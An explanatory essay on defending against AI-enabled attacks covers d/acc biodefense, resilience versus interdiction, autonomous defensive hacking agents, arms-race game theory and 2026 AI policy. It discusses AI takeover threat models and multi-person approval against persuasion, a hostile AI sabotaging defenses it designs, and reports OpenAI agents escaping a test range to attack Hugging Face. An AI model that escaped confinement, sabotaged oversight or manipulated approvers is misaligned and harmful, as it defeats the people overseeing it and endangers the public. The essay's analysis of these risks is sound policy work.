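People can't be restored from backups as computers can, so defenders against a deliberately released disease depend more on prevention and early warning. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check the buyer's identity. This screening may stop an AI agent that needs a laboratory's help, but it fails if one supplier doesn't screen or if a new design doesn't resemble any known pathogen.

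Other defenses work after a release. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) includes a story set in 2042 that shows how several of them might combine. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has funded work on pandemic defense. In the story, scientists identify a virus's sequence, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine within weeks. Air filters have already reduced transmission, and 60 percent of people wear masks when their testers detect the virus and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months.

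He gives rough numbers in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18. If R is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, then

R with defenses = R without defenses / (4 × 3 × 1.5)

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R of about 15 where nobody is immune, and an 18-fold reduction would lower it to 0.83. Buterin estimates that such defenses would reduce R 10- to 20-fold, so his claim that they would stop even measles is correct near the top of that range. At the bottom, R would be 1.5 and measles would keep spreading.

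The result also depends on how many buildings have the equipment. If half of all transmission happens in places without filters, the factor for air falls from 4 to 1.6 and the total from 18 to about 7. Measles would then have an R of about 2, though a disease with an R of 3 without these defenses, similar to early Covid, would still die out. Defenses against spread do little for the people infected at the start. With an R of 0.83, each initial case leads to about six cases in total, so an attacker who directly infects 10,000 people causes about 60,000 infections.

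Attack may be easier in biology than in computing. A company can patch millions of machines overnight, but making a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer. An attacker can also study the defenses before choosing a pathogen. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) points out that defense need not be as easy as attack. Scientists once accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but he expects very capable AI to speed up the search.

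He takes seriously the reply that institutions have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. He thinks this will keep working for a while, but may fail if AI improves too suddenly for institutions to adapt. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider a network of rapid countermeasures modeled on civil defense. Writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they say they have found no satisfactory answer to the spread of such dangerous abilities to small groups. One obstacle is that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

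### Armor for the sheep

Buterin's biological proposals are part of a broader program he calls d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants defenders to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", by speeding up technologies that protect better than they harm without giving a central authority more power.

He distrusts hunting because it tends to require an authority that watches everyone, and a powerful AI could take over that authority's systems and use them to attack. An AI that took over a building's air filters would gain much less. He also favors building AI as tools for now, rather than as highly autonomous agents.

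*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everybody else's defenses stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second strongest should be able to install sensors and filters in buildings. These defenses could help without guaranteeing victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would have a lot to lose and might not attack if the attack would probably fail in part.

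Buterin attaches three conditions to this argument. Local authorities outside the AI's control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He is optimistic about the second condition because he expects that software makers will eventually find nearly all critical flaws before release.

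Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is better where people have a choice, but argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to dress everyone in body armor. He also expects the most capable AI to design many of the defenses, and a hostile one to do a poor job on any that could stop it. In the comments, Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defenses. If the AI left out a great idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that employees who trusted the AI would ever agree on what such an omission proved.

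Sabotage is a serious problem for a vaccine that only the AI understands, but less of one for an air filter, because anybody with a particle counter can check whether the air is cleaner. Kokotajlo also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Davidson replied that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month lag might not matter much.

Yudkowsky's simpler objection in the same discussion was that people rarely build defenses before they need them. The HSE's backups support his point. One of Buterin's proposals in *d/acc* would address this by making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. The hospital would then have a stronger reason to replace its old server, though a small hospital might be unable to afford either the replacement or the damages.

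In addition to resilience, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if liability weren't enough. Industrial AI chips might, for example, stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use each week. This would be a form of interdiction, but it would apply equally to every industrial chip and wouldn't require anyone to find a particular agent.

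### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Two RAND papers from 2026 consider resilience as a strategy for whole countries. Jackson expects a world of frequent AI accidents. He takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. Jackson wants firebreaks, such as limits on how many orders an agent can place in an hour, so that one company's mistake doesn't spread to its customers.

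He also thinks that a resilient country could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Suppose AI gives the leading country 100 units of benefit a year but causes 95 units of damage. A rival starts five years later and gets the same benefits with 5 percent less damage. The leader gains 5 units a year and the rival 9.75, so the rival's total passes the leader's about ten years after the leader began. The rival catches up this quickly because damage nearly cancels the benefits. If the leader's damage were only 50 units a year, the rival would not catch up until 105 years after the leader began.

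In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are more concerned with war. They fear that countries will race recklessly if they expect whichever builds AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear powers built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, which made striking first less attractive. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, a country that fell behind would have less reason to panic, which would ease the pressure toward sabotage that Aguirre describes.

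Jackson sets aside scenarios in which AI threatens human survival, which are much harder to prepare for. An AI trying to take over could use weapons, poison water or hack vehicles, and defenders would have to guard against all of these. It might also invent an attack that nobody had considered. Disconnecting computers from the internet isn't enough, since the Stuxnet worm reached offline machines in an Iranian nuclear plant.

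Requiring several people to approve dangerous actions, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest, would help against an AI that relies on persuasion. If it can persuade any one person 30 percent of the time, and five people decide independently, it persuades all five only about 0.24 percent of the time. But after 100 separate attempts, its chance of having succeeded at least once is 22 percent. The five may also all believe the same forged message, in which case requiring five approvals adds little protection over requiring one.

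Even partial hardening seems worth trying because it works no matter who built the agent. Unlike a guardrail, a second lock on a laboratory freezer makes theft harder for any agent and the people it hires.

### Where the two approaches differ

| | Resilience | Interdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Need to identify the attacker | Usually none | Investigators must at least find its accounts, payments or machines |
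| Speed | Months or years to prepare; fallbacks can start within minutes, but full recovery may take months | Minutes to close an account; months for some warrants |
| Legal authority | Owners can change their own equipment and routines | Companies, courts or foreign governments must agree |
| Collateral harm | Higher costs, slower work and cancelled appointments | Honest customers lose service; extreme measures could cut off whole regions |
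| Need for autonomous AI | Little | Little for closing accounts; perhaps a lot for hunting an agent that adapts |

The first row matters most in the early days of an attack. Jackson notes that most resilience measures work without accurate attribution, so a government can use them before it knows whether a rival, a gang or a rogue agent is responsible. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced this uncertainty.

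According to Jackson, firefighters clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether they have the authority to disconnect a data center because somebody thinks it contains a disruptive agent. Other customers, perhaps including the hospital's own suppliers, may be using the same data center, and the operator may be unable to tell quickly whose software is causing the trouble.

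The last row is more disputed. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, agree that defenders should plan to keep working through attacks instead of expecting to prevent them all. But they want autonomous agents to detect intrusions, contain them, restore systems and learn from the results, with people deciding the ambiguous or high-impact cases. This might speed up the recovery of large computer networks, where thousands of settings need checking, but that benefit doesn't apply to the paper charts or the disk in the locked cupboard. An agent with permission to rebuild every server would also be a good target for an intruder.

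### Expected losses

A simple formula helps in deciding what to pay for:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose a group of hospitals faces 20 attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The table shows how that loss changes if the hospitals and their allies halve one factor after another.

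| Measure added | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Interdiction halves the attempts | 10 | 10% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Software repairs and divided networks halve the chance of success | 10 | 5% | $50 million | $25 million |
| Backups and manual operation halve the loss | 10 | 5% | $25 million | $12.5 million |

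The first halving saves $50 million and the last saves $12.5 million, whatever order they are made in. A hospital should therefore begin with the cheapest one, which will often be better backups, because it can buy those without anyone else's cooperation.

The measures can also affect more than one factor. Good backups may reduce attempts as well as losses, because a gang earns less from hospitals that don't need its decryption key. Interdiction might temporarily increase attempts if an agent reacts to losing some of its copies by attacking sooner.

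The formula is misleading when a single success causes a loss that nobody can recover from. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from two bad outages a year or from a one-in-a-million annual chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, which might leave no economy to pay for repairs. The average loss is the same, but a society can survive the outages indefinitely.

In the irreversible case, the chance of at least one success matters most. With 20 independent attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent a year. Halving both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds reduces it to 40 percent a year, but that is still 92 percent over five years. Halving the loss per success does nothing if the loss is human extinction. To keep the risk at 1 percent a year with ten attempts, defenders would have to reduce each attempt's chance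 of success to about 0.1 percent.

### Attacks on the recovery

The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that a capable agent will also sabotage the recovery, then attack again. Human attackers already sabotage recovery. On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that operators used to control substations remotely, and flooded a call center with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. An agent could also corrupt backups slowly for months before doing anything noticeable, or wait for a storm that kept repair crews at home.

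The Ukrainian crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Two months later the companies still hadn't returned to normal operation, but their customers had electricity. The intruders had prepared for a computer-based recovery and couldn't interfere with the switches once people were operating them. Defenders can likewise choose fallbacks that an attacker can't stop without people or robots on the spot.

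Repeated attacks are harder to withstand. If a hospital's computers run for an average of F days between a restoration and the next successful attack, and each recovery takes R days, they work for a fraction F / (F + R) of the time. If they run for 90 days and recovery takes 10, they work 90 percent of the time. If the agent learns from each attempt and succeeds again 10 days after each restoration, they work only half the time. Staff would become exhausted, and the laboratory would never clear its backlog.

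The hospital could return to 90 percent by recovering in about one day, but few hospitals could do that. Cloud companies, banks and police could also achieve this by closing the agent's accounts and seizing its servers, if that delayed the next successful attack to 90 days. Interdiction is therefore more valuable to a resilient hospital when the agent is persistent, and the hospital's paper charts give the companies and police some time to act.

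## Defense as a reason to build autonomous AI

If closed accounts and paper charts only delay an attack, a hospital's managers may decide that they need their own agent. The defensive necessity argument is that people must build autonomous AI because nothing else can defend against the autonomous AI of others. Researchers, company heads and government officials all make versions of this argument, but to support very different projects.

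### Who makes the argument

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), gives the most technical version of this argument. They argue that skilled hackers are scarce and costly, so attackers have had to choose between careful attacks on a few valuable targets and crude attacks on many. Agents remove that limit because they can make attacks profitable even when most fail. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack with an open model at about $46. At that cost, a gang that earned $20,000 from each success would break even if about one attempt in 435 worked. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that can hack, and want people to treat offensive AI as "essential defensive infrastructure".

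AI companies make a broader version of this argument. In 2023, OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building the technology, that it would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The Independent reported on the second reason in *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. In January 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we empower 'good' actors to keep 'bad' actors in check" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and in the same sentence he called for guardrails on everyone.

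US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Zhuo and colleagues argue for narrow defensive agents. Companies that point to less careful builders are usually defending general AI that can act on its own in almost any field. Bessent argued for staying ahead in a race. Evidence for narrow agents may not support either of the other two positions.

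### Four conditions

The argument works only if the threat is real, bounded tools would fail against it, the agent would succeed, and the agent adds less risk than it removes. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious attack by an agent, f the chance that tools fail to stop it, s the chance that a defensive agent would then succeed, and L the loss from a successful attack. Let r be the yearly chance that the defensive agent itself causes a disaster, and M the cost of that disaster. On average, building the agent is worthwhile when

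p × f × s × L > r × M

Suppose p is 0.5, f is 0.3 and s is 0.4. The agent then stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded in 6 percent of years. If a successful attack costs the hospital $50 million, the agent is worth $3 million a year before counting its own risks.

For hacking, the threat is the easiest condition to accept. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of flaws and working exploits, in which the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The decline began before AI agents existed, and the figures leave out flaws that nobody exploits. By 2025, even an agent that installed every patch instantly would have been too late for 54 percent of these flaws, because attackers had an exploit by the day of publication.

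The evidence that bounded tools would fail is weaker. Zhuo and colleagues explain why safeguards inside AI models don't stop attackers, but those safeguards are on the attacker's AI. Their failure doesn't show that the hospital's own defenses, such as a rule that isolates laptops or a separate network for backups, would fail.

It is also uncertain how well defensive agents would perform. In figures Zhuo and colleagues collected in early 2026, the best agents solved 78.8 percent of problems in a general programming test but only 22.3 percent in a test of patching security flaws. Those figures predate Mythos Preview, so current agents probably do better. Mayoral-Vilches reports that a defensive agent contained attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, and that the same attacks fully compromised both robots when the agent was absent. This compares the agent only with no defense,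 so a simple containment rule might have done as well.

### Keeping a hacking agent confined

Zhuo and colleagues accept that an agent trained to hack is dangerous and propose three precautions. Developers would test each version and restrict it according to its skill. The agent would work only in a cyber range, an isolated copy of real systems that records everything the agent does. Developers would use the agent's findings to write patches and train separate agents that can only detect and repair, and release only those. Zhuo and colleagues admit that it would be a significant challenge to keep the offensive skills in responsible hands.

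The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test of this kind. The Chinese edition of a December UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, cites a Euronews report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into American and Australian government websites.

None of these agents was deployed as a defender. Developers often switch off safeguards during tests, so a finished product with fewer permissions might behave better. But it would work inside the hospital's live network, where a mistake could affect patients immediately. The escape from OpenAI's test counts most directly against Zhuo and colleagues' second precaution.

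Model theft is another problem. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its own systems, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, English edition, 2026). Few other organisations could do that much work. Most hospitals don't need to run a hacking agent, since they can benefit from patches alone.

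### General autonomous AI

The defensive argument for building general autonomous AI has to hold for many kinds of attack, and an agent might not help much against some of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. They point out, for example, that some systems cannot stop running for a repair. An agent could write a patch for a hospital's life-support machine in seconds, but the hospital would still have to wait until no patient depended on the machine before installing it.

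The possible disaster is also much larger. Suppose a general system protected 1,000 hospitals as effectively as the agent in the earlier example, saving $3 billion a year. If losing control of it would cost $10 trillion, the system would be worth building only if the chance of losing control were below 0.03 percent a year. Nobody can measure such a small chance for a system that doesn't exist yet. Many of the people who would bear the loss also never agreed to the risk.

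Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the first atomic test, which scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote in a memo of 30 November 2026 that even if the company builds perfectly aligned AI, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

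### Being first

Racing to build the strongest AI is supposed to protect people by making sure responsible people have it first, and a lead does have some defensive value. For example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. They may now have time to respond before anyone can use it.

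But a lead doesn't take existing models away from attackers. They could keep using the Chinese models that worry Bessent, however good American ones became. Racing also gives rivals a reason to build more dangerous agents. Miles Brundage argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security.

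The pressure would be greatest if companies fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade's progress would take a year. They think a country that started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

### The security dilemma

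Scholars of international relations call part of this problem the security dilemma. When one country strengthens its defenses, its neighbor cannot be sure they are only for defense, so it strengthens its own. The first country then takes this as proof that it was right to start.

Defensive agents make this worse because they are hard to tell from offensive ones. Suppose country A trains an agent to find flaws in the software its hospitals use. Country B's hospitals use the same software, so A's agent could also help A break into them. B trains a larger agent for protection, and A's officials cite it when they ask for money for their next one. This can happen even if neither country wants a war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive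 inspection of military and economic secrets.

A simple game shows when the two countries might stop. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for A.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A builds | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If building alone is worth 4, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. If building alone is worth only 2, A's best choice depends on how likely B is to hold back. If that probability is q, holding back is worth 3q to A and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should hold back when q is above one half.

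A country can therefore have good reason to stop if being the only one with a powerful agent is less attractive than it looks, perhaps because the agent might escape or provoke an attack. The country also needs to be able to inspect its rival closely enough to trust it.

A mistaken belief about a rival's capabilities can be as dangerous as the capabilities themselves. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, because the attacker couldn't test the attack and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to destroy its ability to retaliate may attack first.

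Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer, since the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has. Her reasoning supports openness more than speed, because countries in a close race have strong reasons to hide their progress, which would prolong the uncertainty she wants to end.

### When only one side stops

People who favor building often reply, correctly, that restraint by one side does not stop the others. UA.News reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. AISI estimated that open models trail the best private ones on hacking by four to seven months. If open-model developers keep working at the same pace, a six-week delay uses up between a fifth and a third of that lead.

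But building a second powerful agent doesn't remove the first, as in Aguirre's account of the race to AGI. The defense argument is a good reason to want limits that bind everybody, and it supports racing only if such limits are impossible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that countries will stop voluntarily. Militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and a treaty that nobody can verify would leave each side afraid of the other's secret work. They also reject a single American project to build superintelligence first because, like Aguirre, they expect that rivals would attack it.

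"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that these fears already keep countries in check, a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tries to dominate others with AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities. Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. Burying a data center, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

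In the game above, the threat of sabotage could reduce the value of building alone from 4 to 2. A country that relies on bounded tools could also use spies, hackers and missiles to threaten a rival's large, well-funded system before the rival finished it. Banks and cloud companies can't switch off such a system.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the standoff stable by explaining in advance what they would do at each stage, placing large data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

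Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a project. Suppose a finished project is worth ten times what it costs, and its owner fears nothing except losing it. The owner will go ahead unless rivals would stop the project more than 90 percent of the time. To stop it, the rivals have to notice it, decide to act and succeed. If each step is 90 percent likely, they stop it only 73 percent of the time. The threat of wider hostilities could deter the owner more strongly, but it would also be more dangerous to carry out.

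Secrecy makes sabotage easier to carry out but less useful as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks, but a developer who blames a failed run on a bug receives no warning. One who suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Mueller, who studies how to prevent attacks on AI projects, points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter attackers who can stay hidden. Governments might therefore use sabotage too readily.

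Mueller also lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree not to harden their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. This would be a large concession for a country whose hospitals depend on those data centers.

It is also unclear which projects rivals should stop. AI improves gradually, and training a commercial model may look much like training a dangerous one. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a rival's advanced AI threatens national survival less than Hendrycks and colleagues assume, which weakens the case for taking the risks of sabotage. Sabotage also doesn't stop a gang from using a stolen model, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on tracking chips and protecting finished models from theft to address that threat.

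### Limits that bind everyone

Aguirre's ban and the forcible prevention that Byrnes considers would also keep the most dangerous agents from existing. Inspectors might enforce such limits with chip controls like those Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Sellers would need a license for each transfer of advanced chips, and inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to check whether the chips were still in place and satellites to look for undeclared data centers.

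Limits on autonomy are harder to check than limits on chips. Inspectors can count chips with a camera, but to find out whether somebody has attached a "master" program to a tool, they would need access to the software and records of how its owners use it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, to protect secrets, AI inspectors could examine these and report only whether the owners had followed the rules, though they call the idea speculative.

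Vaynman and Volpe propose narrower controls, under which an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies would make military systems recognizably different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware. This would address the security dilemma directly, because country B could see that country A's hospital agent ran on hardware unsuited to an attack. Both countries could still build powerful agents.

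Amodei's proposals of November 2026 concern the pace of AI development. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Under his plan, the government could block the training or release of a dangerous model. According to UA.News, he would also limit how fast AI improves itself, and would rather restrict models that reach dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards than cap computing power.

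One of his measures is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help. If the new model makes the work 25 percent faster, using it at once cuts the time to 144 days. With a 90-day wait, the company does half the work at the old speed and the rest in 72 days, for a total of 162, so the wait adds 18 days. If the new model makes the work ten times as fast, the company would need 18 days without the wait and 99 with it, so the wait adds 81 days. The rule therefore slows development much more once AI's help becomes dangerous than while it is modest.

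OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. A company would have to prove its safeguards work at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring a system's level partly by how well the model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate that measure differently. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

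David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier of AI, but would let regulators set the threshold. A narrow rule would spare small companies but might miss a small model that someone had adapted for hacking.

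### Slower development and talks with China

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slowing down. Four days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed obstacles including profit, competition with China and resistance from President Trump. The companies have since signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Axios reported in early December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

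Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust laws, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies could legally do so. A law requiring the slower pace would remove that problem, but it would bind American companies and not Chinese ones.

Talks between the U.S. and Chinese governments have so far dealt mostly with avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. In September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, officials didn't know whether China or a rogue agent had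 attacked them. A direct channel would have let them ask China at once, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Chinese government's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general and says Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Neither account mentions a limit on what the two countries may build. A person's involvement can also provide very little oversight. The Cipher Brief cites reports that Israeli operators, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender without time to verify them.

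In a speech at the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips on the day Trump and Xi met. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, but a binding limit on both countries would require Trump to reverse his position.
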